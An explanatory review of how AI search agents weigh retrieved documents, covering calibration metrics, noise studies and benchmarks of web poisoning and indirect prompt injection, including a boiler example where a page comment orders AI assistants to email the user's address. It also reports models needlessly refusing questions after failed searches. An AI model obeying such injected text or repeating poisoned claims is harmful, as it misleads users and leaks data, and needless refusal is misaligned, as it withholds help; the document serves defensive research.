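# Calibrated distrust: how an AI agent can judge the documents it retrieves

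## What an agent has to judge about a retrieved document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and a language model uses them as input to answer a question. The model's training data does not include a client's files or news from after training ended. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to supply this missing information. The search system, or retriever, takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents, each with a score. Some retrievers score a document by the words it shares with the query. Others convert the query and the document into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are, so they can also find documents that make the same point in different words.

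In the simplest form of RAG, a program runs one search on the user's question and passes the results to the model. In agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues call a system agentic if the model makes these decisions, even if it chooses to search only once. A program that searches five times on a fixed schedule therefore doesn't qualify.

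### One run of the loop

*Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes a short run by Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to search while it reasons. The model is asked who will take the throne after the queen dies. It first reasons that it needs to search for the answer, then writes the question word for word as a query between two markers. The markers interrupt the model's writing and trigger the search. The retriever returns three documents, the first about succession to the British throne, and the software adds them to the model's input. The model then reasons that the heir apparent will take the throne, so it needs to find out who is heir apparent to Elizabeth II. A second search returns three more documents, the first a general article on heirs apparent. The model judges that it has enough information and answers "Charles, Prince of Wales".

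*Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on training retrievers for this kind of search, describes the same loop formally. In turn *i*, the model writes reasoning *tᵢ* and a query *qᵢ*, and the retriever returns a set of passages *Dᵢ*, which stay in the input for every later turn. A bad passage in the first turn can therefore affect the next query and the passages it retrieves, as well as the answer.

Tian and colleagues count the answer about Charles as correct because it matches the one in their test set, but it has been out of date since September 2022, when Elizabeth II died and Charles became king. Pages that were accurate when written would lead an agent to the same answer today, and nothing in the loop checks whether they are still accurate.

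An agent on the open web often has to judge a document without seeing its full text. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a search result as four fields: an address, a title, a short snippet and, when the software can fetch it, the text of the page. In the paper's own store of ordinary search results, about 30% had only the snippet in place of the page text, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading.

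### Relevance, reliability and authority to instruct

Suppose a user writes to an agent: "My Marlow C4 boiler shows a pressure warning. Find out what the gauge should read when the system is cold, then follow the steps in the maker's manual to clear the warning in my heating app." The boiler is invented, and its correct cold reading is 1.2 bar. The retriever returns five pages in this order.

| Rank | Page | Relevant? | Reliable? | Authority to instruct? |
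|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "C4 pressure guide" that a valve seller wrote to catch this very search. It gives 2.5 bar and recommends the seller's valve. | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | A blog post by a homeowner who misread the gauge. It also gives 2.5 bar. | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | The maker's support page, with the correct 1.2 bar. In the comments below, a visitor orders AI assistants to email the user's address to a repair firm. | Yes | Yes, apart from the comment | No |
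| 4 | The maker's manual, with 1.2 bar and the steps for clearing the warning. | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those steps |
| 5 | An encyclopedia article on why heating systems lose pressure. It has no figure for this boiler. | Only loosely | Yes | No |

Relevance is how far a document is about what the query asks. Reliability is how likely its claims are to be true. Authority to instruct is whether a piece of text can legitimately direct the agent's actions. These three judgments differ in almost every row. The two pages at the top are directly relevant but wrong. The support page is right about the boiler, but an agent that trusted everything on it would give the user's address to a stranger.

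Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have already separated the first two questions. In 2020 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, ran a track on health misinformation in which assessors judged documents for usefulness, credibility and correctness. Under the guidelines of the TREC Health Misinformation Track (2020), assessors were to judge usefulness "independent of the document's correctness and credibility", on the grounds that people who encounter misinformation in a search don't recognise it and find it useful. The track called a document "harmful" if it was useful but incorrect, according to one team's account of taking part, *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021). A search engine built only for relevance would be expected to rank such documents highly.

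The question of authority is newer, because a search engine that only lists pages cannot obey them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules rank above a developer's messages, which rank above a user's. Web pages, files and quoted text have "no authority by default". In one example, a model has to label blog comments as spam or not spam. One comment promotes a cryptocurrency and ends with a line assuring any language model reading it that it is definitely not spam. The model should still label the comment spam, because that line has no authority and is itself evidence of spam.

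Users can give a document authority, as the boiler's owner does with the manual. In an example from OpenAI, a user who asks a coding agent to build a feature expects it to follow the project's own instruction files. But this authority does not make a document reliable. In another OpenAI example, a user tells the agent to follow the security steps on a company wiki, which an attacker has altered to include turning off two-factor authentication. The agent should stop and ask before turning it off.

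Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a comparable document for the Claude models, separates the two questions in much the same way. Under it, the model should be sceptical of unreliable websites, and should treat instructions inside any document or search result as information, however good the source is. Both documents set out aims, and OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully meet the aims in its document.

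The answer to one of the three questions can affect the answer to another. If the body of the boiler manual contains an order to AI assistants, somebody has evidently tampered with it, so the agent has reason to doubt the manual's figures too. The same order in a comment box is no reason to doubt them, because any visitor can write there. An agent can tell these cases apart only if it can see where the comment box begins. Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into pieces before indexing them, and Tang and colleagues point out that the crudest method, a fixed-length window, cuts in the middle of a thought. A piece cut that way might contain the correct pressure and the visitor's comment as continuous text.

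### Kinds of bad document

*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how confident models are when they answer from retrieved text, sorts passages by what they contribute to the answer. A *gold* passage supports the correct answer. An *irrelevant* passage has nothing to do with the query. For the boiler, that might be a page on cold tyre pressures for a car also sold as the C4, which shares enough words with the query for a retriever that counts words to return it. A *related but unhelpful* passage is on topic but lacks the answer, like the encyclopedia article. (The paper labels these passages "relevant", which is easily confused with the ordinary sense of the word.) A *counterfactual* passage supports a wrong answer, like the homeowner's blog.

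Those labels leave out intent. A *poisoned* document is one that somebody planted for the retriever to find, in order to corrupt the answer. The valve seller's guide has the same wrong number as the blog, but its author chose the title and wording to match the search and can publish ten more like it, whereas an honest mistake is no more likely to rank first than any other document.

An *injected* document carries instructions to the model, an attack usually called indirect prompt injection. Its claims about the world may all be true, though a page can be both injected and poisoned. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed instances across thousands of web pages and hosts, most of them variations on a fairly small set of templates.

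### Measuring confidence, ranking and attacks

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Likewise, about 80% of the documents it rates 80% likely to be correct should be correct.

Take ten answers. The agent attaches 90% confidence to five of them and 60% to the other five, and in each group three answers are correct. The 60% group is perfectly calibrated. In the 90% group the agent was right only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.3. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Here that is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. In general,

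$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where *N* is the number of answers, *Bₘ* is the *m*-th of *M* groups sorted by stated confidence, acc is the share of that group that is correct and conf is its average stated confidence. Liu and colleagues use ten groups and, following earlier work, treat an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), names ECE as the most common measure of calibration in deep learning.

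ECE uses absolute differences, so it penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence of the same size equally. An agent could also score an ECE of zero by giving 60% confidence to all ten answers and getting six right, though its confidence wouldn't show which six. Liu and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a correct answer carries higher confidence than an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The original ten answers score exactly 0.5 if ties count as half, because the agent was right just as often when it said 60% as when it said 90%.

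The standard score for rankings is nDCG@10, which Tang and colleagues list for BEIR, a widely used collection of retrieval tests. Human assessors first mark which documents are relevant. Each relevant document then earns credit for its rank, from 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third down to 0.29 for tenth, and none below that. The score is the total credit divided by the total for the best possible order, so it runs from 0 to 1.

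With relevance judged as a plain yes or no, the list of boiler pages scores a perfect 1, because the four pages that contain an answer to the question fill the first four places. If the harmless encyclopedia article moved to the top and pushed those four down one place, the score would fall to 0.76. If the valve seller's guide and the maker's manual swapped places, the score would stay the same.

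Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same things agree. Suppose a method predicts the order of five searches from best to worst, and assessors then establish the true order. Spearman's coefficient, the most common version, is 1 if the orders agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. If the orders differ only by a swap of two adjacent searches, it is 0.9. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) reports a test of this kind comparing nDCG with the quality of the model's answers on 2,724 questions, and concludes that relevance is not a reliable stand-in for usefulness to the model. Even a high rank correlation does not show that a method is calibrated, because the method could put every search in the right order without giving an agent any number it could read as a probability.

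Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does or says what the attacker wanted. If an attacker tries 200 times and gets the desired recommendation 40 times, the ASR is 20%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as an attacked case. Chen and colleagues put the manipulated pages directly into the search results, so their rates apply only to pages that are already there, whereas an attacker on the live web would first have to get a page into the results.

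### Too much trust and too little

An agent that trusts too readily tells the boiler's owner to fill the system to 2.5 bar, or sends off the address. The opposite error is easier to miss because an agent that dismissed all five pages would have an ASR of zero. The boiler would still show a warning, and its owner wouldn't know that the manual had the answer. Anthropic's document says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. Chen and colleagues found both errors in practice, with one leading model rejecting legitimate software and others accepting fabricated products. Any test of an agent's distrust therefore needs both good and bad documents.

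The agent also has to act on what it knows about which source is better. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting reports with each source's track record, then swapped the track records. When asked directly, Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet the swap moved its final choices by zero percentage points. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source 100% of the time, and the swap moved its choices by 100 points. A model can therefore judge a source well without using that judgment, so giving an agent a trust score does not guarantee that the score will affect its choices. The cases had no verified answers, so the experiment cannot show which choices were right.

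Such a score could come from numbers the retriever already produces for every search with almost no extra computation, such as the score of each document, the drop from one score to the next, and the similarity of the top results to each other. Query performance prediction (QPP) is a family of methods that use signals like these to estimate how good a set of results is without human judges, and Tian and colleagues have tried it on queries written by agents. But these signals measure relevance, so for the boiler search, even a flawless predictor of nDCG@10 would give a perfect 1 to a list with the valve seller's guide on top. It is still an open question how much an agent can infer from relevance about whether a page is true and whether its instructions deserve any attention, and what it has to learn some other way.

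## Measuring what poor documents do to accuracy and confidence

Before adding a trust score to an agent, its developer needs to know how the agent treats poor documents without one. In the usual test, the tester asks the agent the same question several times and changes only the documents. The tester supplies pages that are off topic, unhelpful or wrong, as an ordinary search might, but none planted by an attacker. The tester then records how the agent's answers and its confidence in them change.

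### What a robust model would do

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, define how a model should use the documents it retrieves. They first ask it each question without documents. If the model answers correctly from memory, it should still do so whatever the search returns. If it doesn't, it should answer correctly when the documents contain the answer, and otherwise say that the answer isn't available.

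A model that remembers the boiler's 1.2 bar from training should therefore keep that figure after reading the homeowner's blog. A model that has never come across the boiler should take 1.2 bar from the manual, and if it gets only the encyclopedia article, it should say it found no figure. The hard case is a model that doesn't know the figure and retrieves only the blog. The standard requires it to decline, but nothing in the blog's text marks 2.5 bar as wrong, so careful reading alone won't lead it to decline.

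Zeng and colleagues alter good passages instead of planting wrong answers of that kind. They either delete the sentence with the answer or translate the passage into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the answer. They also run real searches with three retrievers and give the model the top three results. Separately, they add typos and padding to the questions. The score is the share of cases in which the model does what the standard requires.

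One paper tested nine models on 6,000 questions about company filings, economic surveys and US housing programmes. GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 when only the question's wording changed, 0.58 on real search results and 0.44 on altered passages. Qwen3-14B had the best overall score, 0.57, narrowly beating the larger Qwen3-32B. The paper calls altered documents the weak point of every model, although Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini did worse on the real search results.

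### Useless text raises confidence, and contradiction barely lowers it

RARE scores answers but does not measure the model's confidence in them. In NOVA, Liu and colleagues had models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. With three passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, the models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, well above the 0.25 threshold.

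To find the cause, they then controlled the passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote bad passages of each kind, and every question came with its gold passage, either alone or with two bad ones, so the correct answer was always present. The table gives results for two of the models, averaged over four sets of questions and three positions for the gold passage.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
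|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Gold and two related but unhelpful | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Liu and colleagues also compared the average confidence of these two models on two of the question sets. Adding irrelevant or unhelpful passages raised it, while adding counterfactual passages left it roughly the same as with the gold passage alone. The jump in ECE to 0.49 therefore comes from wrong answers that the models gave with about as much confidence as before. AUROC was about 0.5, so low confidence didn't identify the wrong answers either.

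One question was about the home planet of Maggie's father in an episode of *The Simpsons*. The gold passage gave the answer as Rigel VII, and the two counterfactual passages gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama-3.1-8B identified the conflict, chose Omicron Persei 8 because that passage made the most direct statement, and reported 80% confidence. When three sources give three different answers, 80% confidence in any one of them is unjustified unless the model has some other reason to prefer it.

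When Liu and colleagues removed the gold passage, Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 with irrelevant passages, 0.26 with related ones and 0.78 with counterfactual ones. A wrong passage with nothing to contradict it is the worst case for confidence as well as accuracy.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, proposes an explanation. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a web search nearly always returns something, good or bad, so the agent gets no signal that the search has failed. The agent then assumes it has been diligent because it searched, and takes words that a result shares with the query as support for its answer. This is consistent with the rise in confidence with irrelevant text, though the NOVA experiment didn't test the mechanism.

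Search can improve calibration as well as worsen it. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested agents on forecasting questions and found that search helped on macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on politics and on science and technology. It also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions. A developer who measures the effect in one subject can't assume it holds in another.

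### Training a model to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues' remedy starts from three rules. If the passages contradict each other, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without them. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should answer from memory.

To teach the models these rules, the researchers had each one write 16 responses to every training question. Each response had to judge the passages individually, then as a group, and then give an answer and a confidence level. A program kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and applied the rules explicitly. From these, it chose one response per question, the one whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right or to 0% if it was wrong. This reduced 96,000 responses per model to 1,945, and each model was then fine-tuned on its own remaining responses.

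Average ECE across the four models fell from 0.41 to 0.30 on the controlled passages and from 0.49 to 0.30 on ordinary search results. On the *Simpsons* question, the trained Llama-3.1-8B gave 10% confidence. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points in three models but fell by about five in Llama-3.1-8B, whose calibration improved most on the controlled passages.

Writing the rules into the prompt, without any training, lowered ECE on the controlled passages to 0.35, about half the gain. When models were trained on the answers and confidence figures but not the judgments about passages, ECE was 0.41. The models seem to need to work through the evidence before they can give a sensible confidence figure.

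An ECE of 0.30 is still poor, and the rule about contradictions can lead an agent to discard a correct page. Suppose an agent finds an old page that calls Charles the heir and a new one that calls him king. If its training data ended before September 2022, following the rule means giving the wrong answer from memory and ignoring the page that would have corrected it. The rule protects a model from false pages, but discarding the true ones that contradict them makes sense only if the model cannot tell which source is better.

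*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a larger gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. On five sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036 and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. Training on fixed examples also reduced overconfidence, but cut correct answers to between 21% and 22.4%. NOVA used a different test, so the 0.036 can't be compared directly with 0.30. The results do suggest that training can improve poor calibration in small models.

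### One useful passage among nine, and none among ten

A model can also react to bad documents by refusing to answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked short factual questions with no documents, with ten unhelpful ones, and with one helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones. They sampled 16 answers to each question and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. They computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and constant 50% confidence would score 0.25.

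For a Llama model on English questions, the score was 0.127 with no documents, 0.192 with ten unhelpful ones, and 0.026 with one helpful passage and nine unhelpful ones. Adding ten more unhelpful passages to that last set barely changed the score (0.028). The model could apparently pick out the helpful passage, at least when the passages were short and the questions simple.

With nothing useful to spot, it did badly. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B, where "handled correctly" includes proper refusals as well as correct answers.

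| Documents | Handled correctly | Refused, of questions it could answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0% |
| Ten unhelpful | 29% | 36% |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 86% | 0% |

So this model did worse after an unsuccessful search than with no search. It failed the first half of RARE's standard, because it refused questions that it could have answered by ignoring the results. Refusing more often didn't make it safer, because among the questions it still answered, the share it got right fell from 41% to 17%.

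These results are compatible with NOVA, where two useless passages harmed calibration even though the gold passage was present. Liu and colleagues compare with a gold passage alone, whereas Zhou and colleagues compare with no documents. A mixed set of documents can easily be better than no documents but worse than a gold passage alone.

The effect of poor documents on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence in words or numbers, ten unhelpful documents gave a better Brier score than no documents in all eight comparisons, in one case 0.139 against 0.445. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, the result was mostly the reverse. The scores leave out refusals, so part of the apparent improvement may come from models declining to answer questions they would have got wrong. A claim that bad documents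 harm calibration is incomplete unless it states the baseline and the measure of confidence.

Training has mixed effects on refusals. Teaching Qwen2.5-7B to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong raised its needless refusals with ten unhelpful documents from 36% to 68%. Including unhelpful documents in the training examples worked better, raising the share of questions handled correctly from 29% to 62%, but it lowered that share from 86% to 79% in tests with a helpful passage. Zhou and colleagues then compared the uncertainty of the model trained on unhelpful documents with and without the retrieved documents, to decide when it should rely on memory. With ten unhelpful documents, this method raised the share handled correctly to 73%, with needless refusals at 18%.

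### Whether random documents can help

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, found evidence that some useless text improves answers. They gave small models a passage containing the answer and added other passages. Related passages without the answer lowered accuracy. Placing just one before the passage with the answer cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 43%. Random Wikipedia passages seemed harmless or even helpful, and with 14 of them Llama 2's accuracy reached 59%.

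In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the question is who owned the *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo, and the gold passage states that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. Given that passage alone, the model answered "Han Solo". When passages about a novelist and the versions of Android were placed before it, the model answered "Lando Calrissian". The largest gain, about 35% in relative terms, came from adding random passages to ordinary search results. Even strings of random words helped. The researchers suggested that the extra text prevented a breakdown in how the model spreads its attention, but they did not settle on an explanation.

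*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) extended the idea by sorting seven kinds of noise into harmful and beneficial. It lists increased confidence as a benefit. Given NOVA, that looks more like a warning sign, since a model can gain confidence from uninformative text.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 2024 results and then examined what the models had written. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), the software cut every answer off at 15 tokens, and models trained for chat received plain text without the chat format they expected. Many answers marked wrong were unfinished sentences or needless refusals. Under the original prompt, Llama 3 scored 15% with the gold passage alone and 69% with 12 random passages added. Noise seemed to help greatly, but 74% of the model's outputs were placeholders such as a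 row of underscores.

With the chat format, a 100-token answer limit and a simpler instruction, Llama 3 scored 87% with the gold passage alone and 85% when 14 random passages were added. Llama 2 fell from 81% to 79%, and Qwen2.5 stayed at 87%. Random text had helped earlier mostly because it compensated for a bad prompt. It still raised Qwen2.5's score by two points under a different instruction.

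This refutes the general claim that random text helps, but it might still help when added to ordinary search results, the setting that produced the 35% gain. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced that benefit with the old prompt but tested the improved prompts only with the gold passage placed next to the question. Until somebody tests the improved prompts with ordinary search results, there is no good reason to pad an agent's input with random pages.

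### What may have changed with stronger models

Most of these figures come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues name as a limit of their work. Tests on larger models from 2025 suggest that irrelevant text now reduces accuracy only slightly, but that text that looks relevant can still reduce it severely. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions that require retrieved documents. Random documents lowered its score by between half a point and three points. Hard negatives, which are documents that resemble useful ones but don't help, cut its score from 84 to 33 on one set and from 87 to 37 on another, but by less than two points on the third.

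Irrelevant text does more harm in some tasks than in others. *What Should I Cite?* (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lists of papers to cite from, some of them irrelevant. The models kept 80% to 90% of their normal performance when 20% of the papers were irrelevant, and 75% to 85% when more were. Choosing what to cite depends on the whole list, whereas answering a factual question may need only one passage.

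Better reasoning doesn't fully protect a model from poor documents. *TRIO* (2026) replaced up to three of the top five passages with ones ranked around 1,000th and found that Search-R1, which can search more than once, was more sensitive to the change than other systems. A test with a single fixed search would miss any effect on such an agent's later queries.

NOVA's two findings about confidence are the ones that most need repeating on current models. GPT-6 Sol made full use of track records in the experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, which shows that a current model can respond strongly to evidence about its sources. The insensitivity to contradiction found in 8-billion-parameter models may therefore not carry over. But that experiment didn't measure calibration, and a model could choose the better source every time and still be far too confident in it.

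Some older results are weak evidence about current systems. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that retrieving five passages instead of three brought in the right source more often but made the answers worse. The model was the small flan-t5-base, which has an input limit of 512 tokens, and five passages together averaged 470. The nearly full input may explain much of the loss, and a model with a long input limit wouldn't have that problem.

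### A test to run

The main choice in such a test is which kind of bad document to use. Many published tests swap in random passages, as *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) does for roughly 30%, 50% and 70% of the results. Its system lost little accuracy, but random passages are the mildest kind of noise. *MUDDLE* (2026) tests topical and random distractors separately, which is safer because an average over both can hide a severe weakness to topical ones. The procedure below does the same and needs no access to the model's internals.

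1. Collect at least 150 questions with answers that you have checked, including some about events after the model's training. Liu and colleagues put the margin of error on ECE at about ±0.08 for 150 questions and ±0.035 for 800.
2. Ask each question several times with no documents, and mark it as known if the model is usually right. Then ask it with only a correct passage. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, run both baselines before testing the full system, because a model's score on one doesn't predict its score on the other.
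3. Prepare two bad passages of each kind for every question. Draw the irrelevant ones at random. For related but unhelpful ones, take high-ranking search results and check by hand that they lack the answer. For counterfactual ones, copy a good passage and change the answer.
4. Run the correct passage with each pair of bad ones, then run each pair without it. Shuffle the order with a fixed random seed. To test an agent, replace its search tool with one that returns these passages, and let it search again if it wants to.
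5. Ask for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, leave room for a full reply, and allow the model to say that it can't tell. Read 20 or 30 raw outputs before scoring anything, since cut-off answers produced much of the supposed benefit of noise.
6. For each condition, record accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC. Count refusals separately for known and unknown questions.
7. Work out how many known questions the model gets wrong once it has documents. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) calls this the parametric override rate. If the agent gives no numbers, the same paper's method of grading its wording by hand as hedged, neutral or definite will do for confidence.

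If confidence rises when you add irrelevant passages, the agent is treating the amount of text as evidence. If confidence stays level when you add counterfactual passages, the agent isn't noticing disagreement. An agent that refuses many questions it knows the answers to is giving up when a search fails, and telling it to distrust its sources more would probably make that worse.

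## Measuring how search agents respond to manipulated web pages

In March 2026, a Chinese television programme on consumer rights invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and user comments about it across the web. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* that several chatbots then named Apollo-9 among their top recommendations. Writing web pages so that AI systems find and repeat them is called generative engine optimization (GEO). It can be honest marketing, but it can also promote a product that doesn't exist. Pages that look like good evidence can mislead a model without containing any instructions to it.

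### How SearchGEO works

Chen and colleagues built a test called SearchGEO to measure how often agents turn such pages into recommendations. It has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question comes with a reference answer and an invented product or service that the attacker wants the agent to recommend, such as a supplement for type 2 diabetes. In the test, the user is honest, and the attacker can publish pages but can't alter the search engine, take over a government or university site, or see the agent's instructions.

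The agent's search tool returns up to ten results, most of them saved from real Google searches. In an attacked case, planted pages replace the first result or the first three. Follow-up searches that differ enough from the original question get clean results. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attack conditions, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacked.

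GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, counting an attack as successful if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". After the researchers corrected one of its mistakes, none of the 572 clean answers counted as a success. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the first drafts of the planted pages and was one of the models tested, so the results could have been biased in its favour. However, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its verdicts on a sample, and rewriting a sample of the pages with Claude changed at most one result, so GPT-5.4-mini's good score is probably genuine.

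### Pages that look like evidence

The attacks manipulate different things. In the boiler example, a forged-authority attack might use a pressure guide from an invented heating institute. In a false-consensus attack, the valve seller would publish several pages of different kinds, such as a news story and a forum thread, that all give 2.5 bar and don't mention each other. In a citation-chain attack, a review would cite the institute and a forum thread would cite both.

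| Attack | Mean ASR, 13 models | Highest ASR for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives the agent an order | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text that states a false finding | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Search snippet with a claim that the page lacks | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| False consensus | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority plus citation chain | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Instructions hidden in web pages almost never worked, but on Gemini 3 Flash, text hidden in the same places succeeded 18.2% of the time when it was worded as a research finding. So a model can be good at ignoring injected instructions and still accept false evidence.

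Across all six conditions, ASR was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These overall rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks, because three of the six barely work on most models. Over the last three rows of the table alone, Gemini 3 Flash averages 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero successes in 264 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or somewhat more because the attempts share 44 questions.

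The attack success rate (ASR) also varied by subject. Averaged over models and attacks, it was about 5% in finance, 7% in health, 19% in law and 22% in consumer technology.

The two most robust models seem to have resisted manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the clean ones. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on information from its training. That would protect it only on subjects its training covered well.

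### The number and rank of planted pages

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. In the false-consensus attack, the attack success rate was 39% with one page, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same forged-authority page up to three times made little difference. Rank in the search results had no significant effect. Three false-consensus pages succeeded 77% of the time at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, but with about 44 cases per position, the test could easily miss a difference of ten points.

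Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found that rank mattered a great deal. They collected real search results for 225 products, replaced the main brand on selected pages with an invented one, and changed nothing else. A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases when it ranked first, but in only 1% to 4% when it ranked lower. The most likely explanation for the disagreement with the SearchGEO comparison is that this rank test used one altered page, whereas SearchGEO used three that supported each other. A single page may need to rank first to fool a model, even though three agreeing pages can do so from anywhere in the list. Nobody has tested both arrangements on the same models.

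*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates a social network of agents that also search the web. It reports that acceptance of false claims reached about 99% when all ten results per search were fabricated.

More publishers don't always make a claim more persuasive. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, three reports that all relied on one unsupported source. The model wrongly treated the claim as verified 78.3% of the time when several publishers carried the reports and 75.0% of the time when a single publisher carried them, which is no clear difference. The single-publisher rate was already so high that adding publishers had little room to raise it. The SearchGEO result is therefore a reason for caution about defences that count agreement among documents, but the size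 of the effect may not carry over to other models.

### Answers that shift without a recommendation

An attack can also influence an answer without making it recommend the product. Chen and colleagues had the judge score each answer from 0 (in line with the reference answer) to 1 (fully in line with the attacker's claim). An answer that mentions the invented product neutrally alongside standard advice scores 0.25, and one that makes it the main recommendation scores 0.75. They then subtracted the score of the same model's clean answer, because some clean answers already differed from the reference. If the score rose by 0.3 or more but the answer did not recommend the product, they called the change a silent shift.

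Silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of the failed citation-chain attacks, about 9% of the failed forged-authority and false-consensus attacks, and 2.5% of the failed hidden-order attacks. Hidden orders moved answers slightly away from the attacker's claim on average, so much of their 2.5% is probably ordinary variation between answers, which makes it a rough baseline for the other attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had silent shifts in 3.0% of its cases, only slightly above that baseline.

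Asking a model to check its own answer doesn't reliably reveal whether manipulated pages have corrupted that answer. On consumer technology questions, models gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw only the question and answer, gave the same answers an average of 0.30. When the attack had failed, the two scores differed by only 0.05.

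### Why rates differ so much between tests

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, mostly in September 2025, and found far higher rates. They tested 17 models on 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. Each case added one unreliable page after five real results, in the first search only. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe answer 90.5% of the time when a program ran a single search for it. The researchers describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the safest configuration when it decided for itself when to search, with unsafe answers 4.6% of the time.

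The rates are high partly because the test includes only cases in which the unreliable page had already misled a baseline model, Qwen3-8B, and that model behaved safely without the page. This excludes attacks that could never work, but it also means the 90.5% applies only to cases already known to mislead a model. Neither this figure nor the SearchGEO average of 13.4% estimates how often agents mislead people on the live web.

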